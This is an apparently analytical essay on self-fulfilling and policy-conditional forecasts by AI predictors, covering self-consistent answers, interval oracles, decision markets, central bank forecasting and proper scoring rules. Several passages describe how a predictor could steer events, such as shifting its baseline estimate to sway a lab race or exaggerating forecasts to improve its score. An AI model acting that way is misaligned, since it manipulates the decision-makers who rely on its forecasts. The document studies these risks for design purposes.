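Setting g(p) = p gives p = 0.425 / 2.25, or about 19%. This answer is now self-consistent, and once it is given, the chance of a pause is about 44%.

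Repeatedly changing the forecast to match the risk it produces doesn't lead to a stable answer. Each point added to the forecast lowers the risk by 1.25 points, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. Starting at 20%, the forecast would move to 17.5%, then to 20.6%, 16.7% and 21.6%, and would end up alternating between 5% and 30%. A scaffold can avoid this by narrowing the range in private. The risk is higher than announced after a forecast of 10% and lower after one of 30%, so the answer lies in between. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time, first 20%, then 15%, then 17.5%, gets within a point of the answer after a handful of queries.

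Even then, an inaccurate forecast would be safer. If the forecast is 19%, the overall risk is also 19%. A forecast of 30% would make the pause certain and reduce the risk to 5%, but it would be wrong by 25 percentage points. A scaffold that releases only self-consistent answers gives up that reduction in risk so that people can believe its forecasts as stated.

### Rules for picking one number

Bengio and colleagues require every choice outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. They would accept criteria including how well calibrated the predictor is on its training data, how small the mismatch is, results on a fixed set of tests, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. This requirement covers how people write the rule but leaves open which number the rule should select. In the race, the same predictor supplies all three answers, so calibration and test results can't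 separate them. All three also have a mismatch of zero, so only the estimates of harm can separate them.

One of the paper's suggestions is to choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Which answer that is depends on what the designers name as the harm. If they name a release before the tests are finished, the scaffold picks 15%, which is accurate and safer than the alternatives, and looks like the best available outcome. If they named a rival country's lead in AI, and a race made that lead less likely, the same rule would pick 85%. The paper accepts that the scaffold's choice then depends on consequences, but argues that this is tolerable because people can inspect the criterion, regardless of who has the right to set it.

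The guardrail can narrow the choice before any such rule applies. Suppose the no-answer baseline for the race is 45%, and the guardrail blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of the harm. Publishing 85% would multiply the odds of a release before the tests are finished by about seven, so the guardrail would block it. Publishing 50% would multiply them by only 1.2, and publishing 15% would lower them, so both answers would pass. With a baseline of 80%, even 85% would pass, because it would raise the odds by less than half.

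In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule, picking the answer that commits least about the future, which they describe as blind to consequences. They don't define commitment, but a natural reading is that a probability near 50% commits less than one near 0 or 100%. On that reading, the scaffold would release 50% in the race example. This keeps any preference for or against a race out of the rule, but the released answer still affects whether a race happens. It makes the chance of a race 50% when 15% was available, and it is the only answer that a small error would destabilize.

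### Releasing a range instead

Heitzig worries that if a capable system has any choice over which self-fulfilling number to release, it could learn to use that choice for its own ends. He would remove the choice by having the oracle release a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

The rule rests on a demanding version of self-consistency. Someone who reads "between 15% and 45%" may settle on 20%, or on the upper half of the range, and act on that. Heitzig wants the answer to be right whatever part of it people adopt. He also wants it to include no probability that could not come about in this way. Writing f(C′) for the chance that results when people act on the set C′, he requires

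C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The released set C must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some subset of it. These subsets include the empty set, which represents giving no answer, so C always includes the no-answer baseline.

A simpler condition would require only that the chance resulting from C lie somewhere in C, but "0% to 100%" would always satisfy it, and there would often be no smallest set that does. In Heitzig's startup example, announcing 10% makes 10% come true and announcing 90% makes 90% come true. Each number satisfies the condition alone, so someone would still have to choose between them. Under the stricter condition there is always a smallest set, which the oracle releases. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which requires only that enlarging a set never removes any of the possible reactions to its parts. The reaction function doesn't have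 to be continuous.

If the oracle may answer only with an unbroken interval, the answer is easy to calculate for questions like the race. It is the range covered by the repeated announcements in Heitzig's theorem, starting from the no-answer baseline. With a baseline of 45%, the announcements go from 45% to 32.5% to 15% and stop there, so the answer is 15% to 45%. With a baseline of 55%, they go from 55% to 67.5% to 85%, so the answer is 55% to 85%. The race meets the theorem's two conditions on g, but this shortcut also needs the assumption that readers' reaction to a range stays within their reactions to the numbers in it.

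Both intervals leave out some self-consistent answers. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting will never reach them. He also offers a variant that must include the baseline and every self-consistent answer. For the race, it gives 15% to 85% with either baseline. This variant treats all the possible outcomes alike, but it gives a laboratory director very little information.

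The narrower rule also has a weakness near 50%. With a baseline of 49% it gives a range of 15% to 49%, and with 51% it gives 51% to 85%. These ranges don't overlap, although no predictor could reliably tell the two baselines apart. A system trying to influence the race could no longer choose among the solutions, but it could have nearly as much influence by shifting its baseline estimate two points.

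A range also affects what people do. Suppose executives act on its midpoint. If the forecast is "15% to 45%", they act on 30%, and the chance of a release before the tests are finished is 15%. If it is "15% to 85%", they act on 50%, and the chance is 50%. In Heitzig's version of the founder's story, where ambiguity unsettles her, announcing the full range from 10% to 90% leaves her with a chance of about 41%, close to her baseline of 40%. So the designers who choose between the narrow and the even-handed rule still influence the outcome. But they choose in advance and for all questions at once, which leaves much less room for a hidden preference about any one question.

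A range has a clear advantage when any single number would become wrong once announced. The shortcut doesn't apply to the pause, because a higher forecast lowers the risk, but the general construction does. If governments don't pause without a forecast, the baseline risk is 30%. Announcing 30% would lower it to 5%, so the interval must run from 5% to 30%. Announcing any number in that interval leads to a risk within it. The same is true of announcing the interval itself, as long as people's reaction to a range stays within the span of their reactions to the numbers in it. "Between 5% and 30%, depending on how you respond" is therefore true and fairly informative. Governments that acted on the midpoint, 17.5%, would not pause, while cautious ones that acted on the upper end would.

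The table compares the rules on both examples. The pause example uses the sudden jump at 20%, and both examples use whole percentages. We assume that people act on the midpoint of a range.

| Rule | Race: answer released | Chance of early release | Pause: answer released | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest mismatch | Tie between 15%, 50% and 85% | Undecided | 19% | 30% |
| Lowest predicted harm | 15% | 15% | 20% or more | 5% |
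| Least commitment | 50% | 50% | No self-consistent answer to pick | – |
| Heitzig's interval, race baseline 45% | 15% to 45% | 15% | 5% to 30% | 30% |
| Heitzig's interval, race baseline 55% | 55% to 85% | 85% | 5% to 30% | 30% |
| Even-handed variant | 15% to 85% | 50% | 5% to 30% | 30% |

Lowest predicted harm gives the safest result in both columns, but in the pause case it does so by releasing a number that is false by the predictor's own estimate. A reasonable combination would be to release the self-consistent number when there is exactly one, and a range otherwise. The Scientist AI's scaffold would need some changes, since Bengio and colleagues design it to release a single number. Heitzig suggests that ranges could help the guardrail too. The guardrail could compare the upper end of an estimated range of harm with its threshold, and refer unclear cases to someone else instead of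 only releasing or withholding.

### Estimating reactions that never happen

All these rules assume the reaction function is known, but the predictor has to estimate it. Fornasiere and colleagues consider how to do so accurately an open problem. This is hard partly because the scaffold releases only one answer to each question. If it releases 15%, nobody observes what laboratories would have done after reading 85%, and the predictor must infer their response from how people reacted to other forecasts on other subjects.

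Some of the predictor's errors have limited effects. It might overestimate by five percentage points how likely an event would be if a particular forecast were released. If the scaffold then releases that forecast as self-consistent, the forecast will be five points too high. Errors about what would follow the other possible forecasts don't affect its accuracy.

They can, however, hide that there was a choice. Suppose the predictor underestimates how strongly laboratories react to an alarming forecast, estimating that the chance of an early release rises only to 55% when it would actually rise to 85%. Its estimated curve then meets the diagonal only at 15%. The scaffold would release 15%, which would be correct, and an auditor would find no sign that 50% and 85% had also been available.

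The same mistake changes Heitzig's answer much more. With a baseline of 55%, the predictor would estimate that the figures fall from 55% to 45%, 25% and finally 15%, so the oracle would release "15% to 55%". Based on the true reactions, it would release "55% to 85%". If executives acted on the midpoint of the mistaken range, 35%, the chance of an early release would be 15%, compared with 85% if they had been given the correct range. Because 15% lies within the mistaken range, the forecast would appear to have been right.

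## Forecasts that name the policy they assume

In the pause example, no single forecast could come true, because governments chose whether to pause based on the published number. A predictor could avoid this problem by publishing the risk of catastrophe in both cases, such as "5% if governments pause, 30% if they don't." Both statements would still be true whatever governments did after reading them.

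A policy-conditional forecast predicts what would happen under a named policy or course of action, and usually appears beside forecasts for the alternatives. Publishing these forecasts can still affect which policy people choose, but it should have much less effect on what each policy would lead to.

The question also has to state how people use the predictor. Licensing looked riskier than a compute cap when the predictor was left out but safer when it was in use, so "How risky is licensing?" has no single answer. A fuller question would be "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2040 if a licensing law takes effect in 2028, the regulator uses the predictor to assess every model, laboratories use it for research as much as they do today, and this forecast is public?" Anyone who expects laboratories to use it more can see the assumption and ask for a second forecast.

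### Predicting what each choice would lead to

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) makes one of the fullest arguments for such forecasts, though it concerns hospitals and job centres rather than AI. One of its examples is a model that predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, although asthma also affects the lungs, because doctors had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had then used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and more of those patients would have died.

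The mistake is easy to see in symbols. Let Y⁰ be what happens to a patient if the doctors do nothing, Y¹ what happens if they intervene, and D a number that is 1 if they intervene and 0 if they don't. The outcome that ends up in the records is

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D).

An ordinary forecast predicts Y, so it includes a guess about D, the doctors' own decision. For asthmatics, D was nearly always 1, so the forecast effectively estimated Y¹. The doctors needed Y⁰ to decide whether sending a patient home was safe. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting Y⁰ and Y¹ separately, and call such predictions projections.

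A forecast that doesn't name the policy it assumes also leaves readers unsure what to do. "This patient is at high risk" could mean that she is at high risk unless the doctors intervene, or whatever they do. A minister who reads that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% faces the same ambiguity. If a pause would cut the risk to 5%, the forecast is a reason to pause, but if the risk is 30% either way, it is a reason to put the effort elsewhere.

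Zezulka and Genin reject self-consistent forecasts for decisions like these. A forecaster who wanted the announced risk for asthmatics to still be right after doctors had read it might have to pick a middling number, and the patients would then get middling care and middling results. The forecast would be accurate, but the patients would do worse than they could have. The self-consistent 19% in the gradual version of the pause has the same defect.

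They also reject forecasts chosen for their good effects, partly because the people who use them will eventually notice and stop trusting them, and partly because people may disagree about which effects are good. In their second example, some officials want to give places on job-training courses to the people most at risk of long-term unemployment, while others prefer people at moderate risk, so that places aren't wasted on those who won't find work anyway. An earlier analysis of Swiss data by the same researchers found that training the people at highest risk would narrow the gap between men and women without raising overall long-term unemployment, because training helped those people more. Both camps could have supported that policy, but a forecast built around one camp's goals wouldn't have shown them this. Ministers who disagree about how much economic growth to give up for safety could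 similarly use the same pair of projections.

All of this assumes that publishing a projection doesn't change Y⁰ or Y¹. Zezulka and Genin describe two ways it could. Doctors who read that a patient will do well in hospital might take less care of him there, and a patient who overhears a bad prediction might respond less well to treatment. They think these effects are usually small if different people choose the treatment and give it, and if the predictions stay private or reach patients tactfully. They also limit their argument to predictions about individuals, because the effects of public forecasts on populations are harder to anticipate.

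AI policy often fails both conditions. The regulator who reads a forecast about licensing may also run the licensing system, and the forecast would probably be public. Suppose that the risk under licensing is 8% minus a quarter of the published figure, because a lower figure makes the regulator less careful. If the predictor publishes 6%, the risk is 6.5%. The scaffold can correct for this by setting both the policy and the answer in its query and looking for a self-consistent number, which here is 6.4%:

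P(catastrophe | do(policy = licensing), do(answer = 6.4%)) = 6.4%.

So naming the policy doesn't always remove the forecast's influence, but what remains may be small. Half a percentage point matters much less than the 25 points by which a single forecast could miss in the pause example.

### Why "if the law passes" is the wrong question

A policy-conditional forecast has to describe the effect of imposing the policy. Imposing a law differs from learning that it has passed, just as removing the predictor differs from learning that it is absent.

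Suppose that an AI law is more likely to pass after a warning incident, such as an AI system causing serious but limited damage. With invented numbers:

| | Warning incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 10% | 2% |

The law halves the risk in both columns. But someone who asks how likely a catastrophe is if the law passes, and how likely it is if the law fails, gets

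P(catastrophe | law) = (0.24 × 10% + 0.14 × 2%) / 0.38 ≈ 7.1%

P(catastrophe | no law) = (0.06 × 20% + 0.56 × 4%) / 0.62 ≈ 5.5%.

Here 0.24 is the chance of an incident followed by the law (0.3 × 0.8), and the other weights come from the table in the same way. The law appears to make a catastrophe more likely because 63% of the futures with the law also contain an incident, compared with 10% of those without it, and incidents happen in worlds where AI is dangerous. Statisticians call the incident a confounder, a common cause of the policy and the outcome.

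Imposing the law, or ruling it out, leaves the chance of an incident at 30%:

P(catastrophe | do(law)) = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

P(catastrophe | do(no law)) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8%.

Both pairs of numbers are correct. An insurer who learns only that the law has passed should use 7.1%. But a legislator who compared 7.1% with 5.5% would vote against a law that halves the risk.

The forecaster can correct for this by estimating the law's effect with and without an incident and then averaging the results, as in the last two lines. This only works if the forecaster has thought of the incident. Legislators may also act on information that outsiders don't have, such as a private briefing from a laboratory about what its newest model did in testing.

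A predictor like the Scientist AI might handle this fairly well. Bengio and colleagues describe a slower mode of prediction in which a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question, and the predictor averages its predictions over the cases where they are true and where they are false. If the Explainer proposed "a warning incident occurs before the vote", the predictor could weight the two cases 30 to 70 for the interventional query and 63 to 37 for the plain conditional. The system can return these statements with its answer, so a reader could see that the incident mattered.

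The training data are a harder problem because nobody has tried most of the AI laws under discussion, and much of what people write about them is advocacy. Bengio and colleagues would store such text as a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date, rather than as a fact. This should keep the predictor from repeating a lobbyist's claims about licensing, but it can't supply evidence about what licensing does.

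### Betting on policies

Economists have tried to get forecasts for each policy from markets. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, explain how, using the example of moving American troops. One contract pays $1 if the troops move and a war follows, and another pays $1 if the troops move at all. If the first costs 6 cents and the second 30 cents (invented prices), traders put the chance of war if the troops move at 6/30, or 20%. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay.

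*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of such conditional markets, one for each possible action, together with a rule that turns their prices into a decision. Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to govern in this way. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he also proposed a smaller use, with markets forecasting the share prices of large American companies if their chief executives leave and if they stay.

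The objection is that market prices have the same flaw as the 7.1% and the 5.5%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the forum user Anders_H, set it out, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, has revived it. Dynomight's example is a market on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard rumours that the board's chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true. Traders would therefore bet on a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though they think replacing him would raise it.

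Hanson's 2002 slides already list this problem as "decision selection bias", but he considers it fixable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't include. His reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, recommends letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market, and announcing the decision just before it happens so that nobody fears it will depend on later news.

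In the example of the AI law, keeping trading open until just before the vote would work, because everyone would then know whether there had been an incident. The prices would be 10% with the law and 20% without it if there had been one, or 2% and 4% if there hadn't, and both comparisons favour the law. If trading stopped a year before the vote, traders wouldn't know whether an incident would happen, and the prices would be 7.1% with the law and 5.5% without it, which favours rejecting it. Long-range forecasts, which a government would want when planning AI policy, are therefore the most exposed to this error.

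Dynomight thinks the flaw remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose two coins each have a market, and only the coin with the higher price gets flipped. Coin A is known to land heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better bet on heads, but a trader may pay more for B. She wins if other traders discover that B always lands heads, and she gets her money back if they discover that it always lands tails, because B's price will then fall and its market will cancel.

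A reader answered that this holds only for bids that don't affect which coin gets flipped. Someone whose bid would cause coin B to be flipped can't count on a refund. On this view, the market may still choose the best action, but its prices are unreliable for actions it probably won't choose. This seriously limits its use for AI policy, where people may most want to know about options that governments seem unlikely to take, such as a long moratorium.

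Traders may also gain by causing a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises Othman and Sandholm's result that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no interest in the outcome can profit by getting a worse option selected. Suppose licensing has an 85% chance of preventing any serious incident for five years, and its market price is correct. A compute cap has an 80% chance, but its price implies only 50%. Traders are paid for correcting prices, but only for the policy the government adopts. If the last trader honestly raises the cap's price to 80%, the government adopts licensing, and she earns nothing because the price of licensing was already correct. But if she also pushes the price of licensing down to 75%, the government adopts the cap. The market then cancels her false bets on licensing and pays her for correcting the cap's price.

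The known solution is to make the decision partly random. If every policy has some chance of adoption, the market can pay more for forecasts about the unlikely ones. For a policy with a 2% chance, for example, it would multiply the payout by fifty. On average the trader then earns what she would have earned if the government had tried every policy, so lying about licensing costs her money. Randomising also removes confounding, because incidents can't affect a random choice. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and choosing the policy by coin flip only if both show a one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision-maker must then sometimes choose an action that the forecasts show to be worse. A company could do this with small decisions that it makes every week, but a parliament is unlikely to choose at random whether to license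 AI.

A predictor trained without a stake in the outcome has no bets to protect, so the manipulation problem needn't arise. Confounding still arises, because it comes from the question and not from the predictor's incentives. Confounding also makes past forecasting success less reassuring. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects to treating decision markets like ordinary prediction markets, which don't affect what they predict. The same caution applies to AI systems whose reputations are based on ordinary questions.

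### How central banks forecast what they control

For decades, central banks have forecast the effects of their own decisions. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects inflation, so it can't forecast inflation without making an assumption about the rate it will set. In *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (2005), the economist Charles Goodhart compares three options for that assumption.

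| Assumed interest rate | Who has used it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | Britain until 2004, Sweden and usually the United States in the same period | Often nobody expects it |
| Follows what financial markets expect | Britain since 2004, the euro area, Australia | May differ from what the bank intends |
| Follows the bank's own planned path | New Zealand, then Norway and Sweden | The public may take it for a promise |

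The Bank of England gave priority to the first assumption from 1992 until May 2004. By then it was signalling that rates would rise, and Goodhart considered it inconsistent to say this while basing the forecast on something else. Publishing its own path would have required a committee that already found the next decision hard to agree on rates for many months ahead, whereas in New Zealand the governor was personally responsible for meeting the inflation target and could decide alone. The Bank avoided both problems by using the market's expectations. Other countries made the same change, and by the time Goodhart (2009) published a later version of the paper, Norway and Sweden had moved on to publishing their own paths.

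The market's path is circular, though, because traders try to guess what the bank will do, and the bank then decides using a forecast built on their guess. Goodhart calls this "an incestuous exercise" and cites work by Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford showing that such a loop can become unstable. Bernanke later raised another problem in his 2024 review for the Bank of England, warning that the method could lead a bank to publish projections that aren't its best forecast of the economy (Witmer and Jain, 2026, *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*).

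Although the old assumption of constant interest rates was unrealistic, Goodhart thought it helped to prevent delay. The British committee disliked publishing a forecast in which inflation missed its target two years ahead. If rates were assumed constant, the committee could avoid such a forecast only by changing them immediately. A forecast of AI risk under present policy could likewise prompt a government to act sooner if it would be embarrassed to publish the forecast and do nothing.

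There is only weak evidence that a central bank forecasts best when it uses its own plans, though in theory it should, because it knows more about them than anyone else. Goodhart found that, more than a year ahead, the market's path predicted British interest rates worse than assuming no change. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* finds hardly any significant differences in accuracy between the assumptions when the Bank of England and the Banco do Brasil forecast interest rates, inflation and growth. Perhaps unexpected events cause such large errors that the choice of assumption barely matters. Witmer and Jain, of the Bank of Canada, find that even its staff's projections of its own interest rate have little predictive value beyond one or two quarters.

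The bigger difference may be in how people interpret the forecasts. Many central bankers fear that the public will read a published path as a commitment and give it more weight than it deserves. Sweden's experience suggests that a clear warning can help. In April 2022 its central bank, the Riksbank, published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how interest rates might respond. By June, inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank published a different path for rates. Markets hardly reacted, possibly because the April report had warned that the real response might differ. In Canada, though, some observers took the central bank's pandemic pledge to keep rates low as unconditional and didn't expect rates to rise when inflation did. Witmer and Jain think that professional observers probably understand such conditions but that the general public may not.

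They also mention the risk that if a bank publishes an alarming scenario, people may overestimate how likely the bank considers it. A predictor that published the risk of catastrophe if there were no AI regulation could give the same impression, even if it rated some regulation as almost certain.

The Lucas critique, a well-known argument from economics, limits all forecasts of this kind. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical patterns observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adapt their behaviour to the new rules. To predict the effect of a new policy, a forecaster must therefore understand how people make decisions, not just what they did before. The critique applies directly to a cap on training compute. Past data on AI capability come from a period when laboratories could buy as much computing power as they could afford. Under a cap, they would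 have a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need less. A forecast that reduced computing power but kept the old rate of algorithmic progress would overestimate how much the cap slows them down.

### When people forget the condition

When a conditional forecast becomes famous, critics may ignore its condition. In March 2020, Imperial College London's Report 9 estimated that Covid-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to stop it. People in both countries then did a great deal to slow the virus, but critics still compared the estimates with the actual death tolls.

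The Spectator's *The ten worst Covid data failures* lists the report first, citing its figures of 500,000 deaths without any action and 250,000 if the government didn't tighten restrictions. Britain went into lockdown, so neither condition held, and a lower death toll doesn't show that either figure was wrong. The confusion began within days of the report, when an American article claimed that the lead researcher, Neil Ferguson, had drastically revised the model. Truth or Fiction (2020) rated the claim false and quoted a statement that the estimate without interventions was still up to about 500,000.

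AIER, an American free-market research institute, compared Britain's deaths after a year, a little over 125,000, with the report's other scenarios, in which people did take measures. Britain had adopted all the recommended measures as well as several lockdowns, yet more people died than in those scenarios. This is a fairer test of the report because Britain came closer to meeting the conditions these scenarios assumed, although it still matters when the measures began and how well people followed them.

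AIER is less convincing when it cites Taiwan, which did not lock down in the first year and had 12 deaths against a projected 179,000. Taiwan did close its borders to most visitors, quarantine arrivals and trace contacts. Imperial College London's *Coronavirus pandemic could have caused 40 million deaths if left unchecked* describes the "unmitigated scenario" as one in which the world had not reacted, which is a much stronger condition than having no lockdown.

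Others think the report did well. Graeme Ackland of the University of Edinburgh, who led an independent analysis of it, said the model "proved remarkably accurate" (Imperial College London, *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*). He noted that infections fell during lockdown and rose again afterwards, as the model had predicted. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, looking back, cases had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020, which was within the range the report had considered. That supports one of the model's inputs, but the projected death toll could still be wrong, and it can't be checked because nobody will ever observe how many people would have died if the country had carried on as normal.

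The same thing could easily happen to an AI forecast. Suppose a predictor publishes a 30% chance of catastrophe without a pause and a 5% chance with one, governments pause, and no catastrophe occurs. Newspapers might then report that the predictor had given a 30% chance of a catastrophe that never came. Stating the condition in the same sentence as the number would help, as would publishing the figure for the policy people are likely to adopt beside the more alarming one. A determined critic could still quote the 30% alone, but a careful reader would have a fair chance of understanding the forecast.

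### Can a predictor's use be an assumption?

A central bank's three assumptions have rough counterparts for a predictor. The question can specify that laboratories will use the predictor as much as they do today, as much as outside forecasters expect, or as its owner plans. The first assumption is the easiest to state and probably the least realistic, since a useful system tends to spread. The second is circular if the outside forecasters have read the predictor's forecasts. The third is the most informative about the owner's system, but the owner doesn't control how many similar systems its rivals build. Publishing the plans might also encourage those rivals to hurry.

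The comparison is limited because a predictor's influence has no single measure. A central bank controls one public number, has records of its past decisions, and can change course at its next meeting. A predictor may suggest an experiment in one laboratory, block an AI agent's action in another, and alarm a minister with a published forecast. The assumption that "use stays as it is today" could therefore refer to the number of questions, the share of research decisions that depend on the answers, or the number of laboratories with access, and each could lead to a different forecast. Changing the policy later also wouldn't undo discoveries the predictor had already helped to make.

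Central banks' poor record of predicting their own interest rates is also discouraging. If their staff can predict one familiar instrument only six months ahead, a laboratory can hardly expect to know how people will use its predictor in 2032. The practical answer is to give forecasts for several levels of use. If licensing is safer than a cap whether laboratories use the predictor a little or a lot, a government can choose between the two policies without knowing how much laboratories will use it. If the safer policy depends on the level of use, the government should also decide who may use the predictor, and for what.

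Policy-conditional forecasts suit the catastrophe question best, since governments want to know the risk under each policy they could choose. They can also serve the timeline question, for example by comparing dates with and without a compute cap. But anyone other than the government deciding on the cap, such as an investor considering whether to build a data centre, also needs to know how likely the cap is, and publishing a forecast may change that probability.

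The regulation question is almost entirely of this second kind, because the outcome being forecast, whether the law passes, is itself the decision. Naming a policy helps only with earlier choices, such as whether to propose an amendment, by forecasting how much it would improve the bill's chances. The race question lies in between. A laboratory director can ask how likely a rival is to release first if her own laboratory finishes its tests, and how likely if it doesn't. But her rivals can ask their own predictors the same question, so each forecast must still assume something about what the others will read and do. An agreement between the laboratories would make this easier, because the predictor could then compare the likely outcomes under a single policy covering all of them with those under no agreement.

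## Whether the answers can be checked

People usually judge forecasters by their record. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on about 30% of them, its next 30% forecast deserves some trust. When forecasts affect what happens, such a record is harder to build and much harder to interpret.

### What a track record would show

A self-removed answer describes conditions that no longer hold once someone publishes it. In the earlier example of investors who react to a published timeline, the chance of automation is 40% without a forecast, and 30% plus half the published figure with one. If a predictor correctly gives the baseline of 40% and its owner publishes it, the chance rises to 50%. Over many similar cases, the predictor's answers would look ten points too low. A predictor that wrongly put the baseline at 60% would look perfectly accurate, because publishing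 that figure raises the actual chance to 60%.

A self-consistent answer matches the outcome that follows it, but the answer may have caused that outcome. In the race example, forecasts of 15%, 50% and 85% would each prove accurate. An auditor who saw only a series of published 85% forecasts and the races that followed couldn't tell whether the laboratories would have raced anyway.

When a system forecasts what would happen under each of several policies, only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against an outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example with two roads. A forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict announces a terrible jam there. Every driver takes Route B, her forecast for Route B is right, and nobody finds out that she was wrong about Route A. Similarly, if a mistaken forecast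 that a compute cap would fail persuaded a government to choose licensing instead, the mistake could go unnoticed.

Even the chosen policy may produce only one outcome. Suppose a government adopts licensing and no AI catastrophe happens by 2040. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 95% if the risk was 5%, and 85% if the risk was 15%, so the outcome is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

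### Scoring hidden answers

Erasure, which hides some answers at random, lets people compare a self-removed answer with the world it describes. The difficulty is collecting enough hidden answers. Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance to each of 200 events, and its operator hides 5% of the answers. That leaves about ten to score. The standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically falls from the true one, is

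√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points. Even if the predictor were exactly right, the share of events that happened could easily be 10% or 50%. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 84 hidden answers, and so nearly 1,700 questions at the same rate of hiding.

This calculation assumes that the ten events are independent, but a single breakthrough could settle many questions about AI at once. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 28 points. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. If ten events each have a true risk of 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, and if the risk is 5%, that chance is still 60%.

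Armstrong and O'Rourke also restrict the questions to those whose results an automatic system can measure after the draw hides an answer. A hidden answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors then test the treatment. Scoring "Would licensing prevent a catastrophe?" this way would require a government to adopt licensing whenever the draw hid the answer.

Many questions about AI also take so long to resolve that the owner would probably replace the predictor before it could be scored. Erasure hides only the answer, so even perfect scores couldn't confirm a forecast about a world in which nobody uses the system.

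### What proper scoring rules reward

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on her forecast and on what happens. It is proper if she can never expect to do better than by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. If S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when she believes q, a proper rule satisfies

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p.

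Minus the squared error is strictly proper. When the true chance is q, the expected squared error of reporting p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The squared gap, (p − q)², measures how far the report is from the truth. The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster of asteroids can change only the gap. But if her forecast affects the event, q becomes g(p), and she can also improve her score by making the event more predictable, as with the biased coin. The investors' reaction function, g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, gives these figures:

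| Announced chance | Actual chance | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The best score goes to an announcement of 100%, although automation then has only an 80% chance.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. The paper counts a report as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. For each rule, some reaction functions have exactly one self-consistent report, yet a different report scores better. When smooth reaction functions are drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions on the distribution, the best-scoring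 report is almost never self-consistent.

For squared error, simple calculus shows the reason. At a self-consistent answer, the gap between the forecast p and the outcome's probability is zero, so a tiny change in p barely affects the square of the gap. But the same change alters the outcome's unpredictability at a rate of g′(p) × (1 − 2p), where g′(p) is how many points the outcome's probability moves for each extra point in the forecast. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the answer is exactly 50%. Otherwise, the forecaster can improve its expected score by moving the forecast slightly in one direction.

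How much she gains by exaggerating depends on her influence. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the paper's bound becomes

|p − g(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the best-scoring report and L is the largest number of points by which one extra point in the forecast can move the outcome. If L is 0.1, the best-scoring report is at most five points off. With the investors, L is 0.5, and the bound allows an error of 25 points for an announcement of 100%. The actual error is 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear reaction functions. The best-scoring reports were off by 0.10 on average, measured as the distance between the announced list of five probabilities and the resulting one. These are toy functions, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the reactions of investors or legislators.

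For yes-or-no questions, someone who knows an upper limit on L can design a scoring rule that makes the best report as close to self-consistent as they like, but the rule will penalize the same error exponentially more in some parts of the range than in others. The paper compares this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. No proper rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes, such as which of three laboratories will automate AI research first. When there are several self-consistent answers, these rules still favour the highest or the lowest, which are 85% and 15% in the race example.

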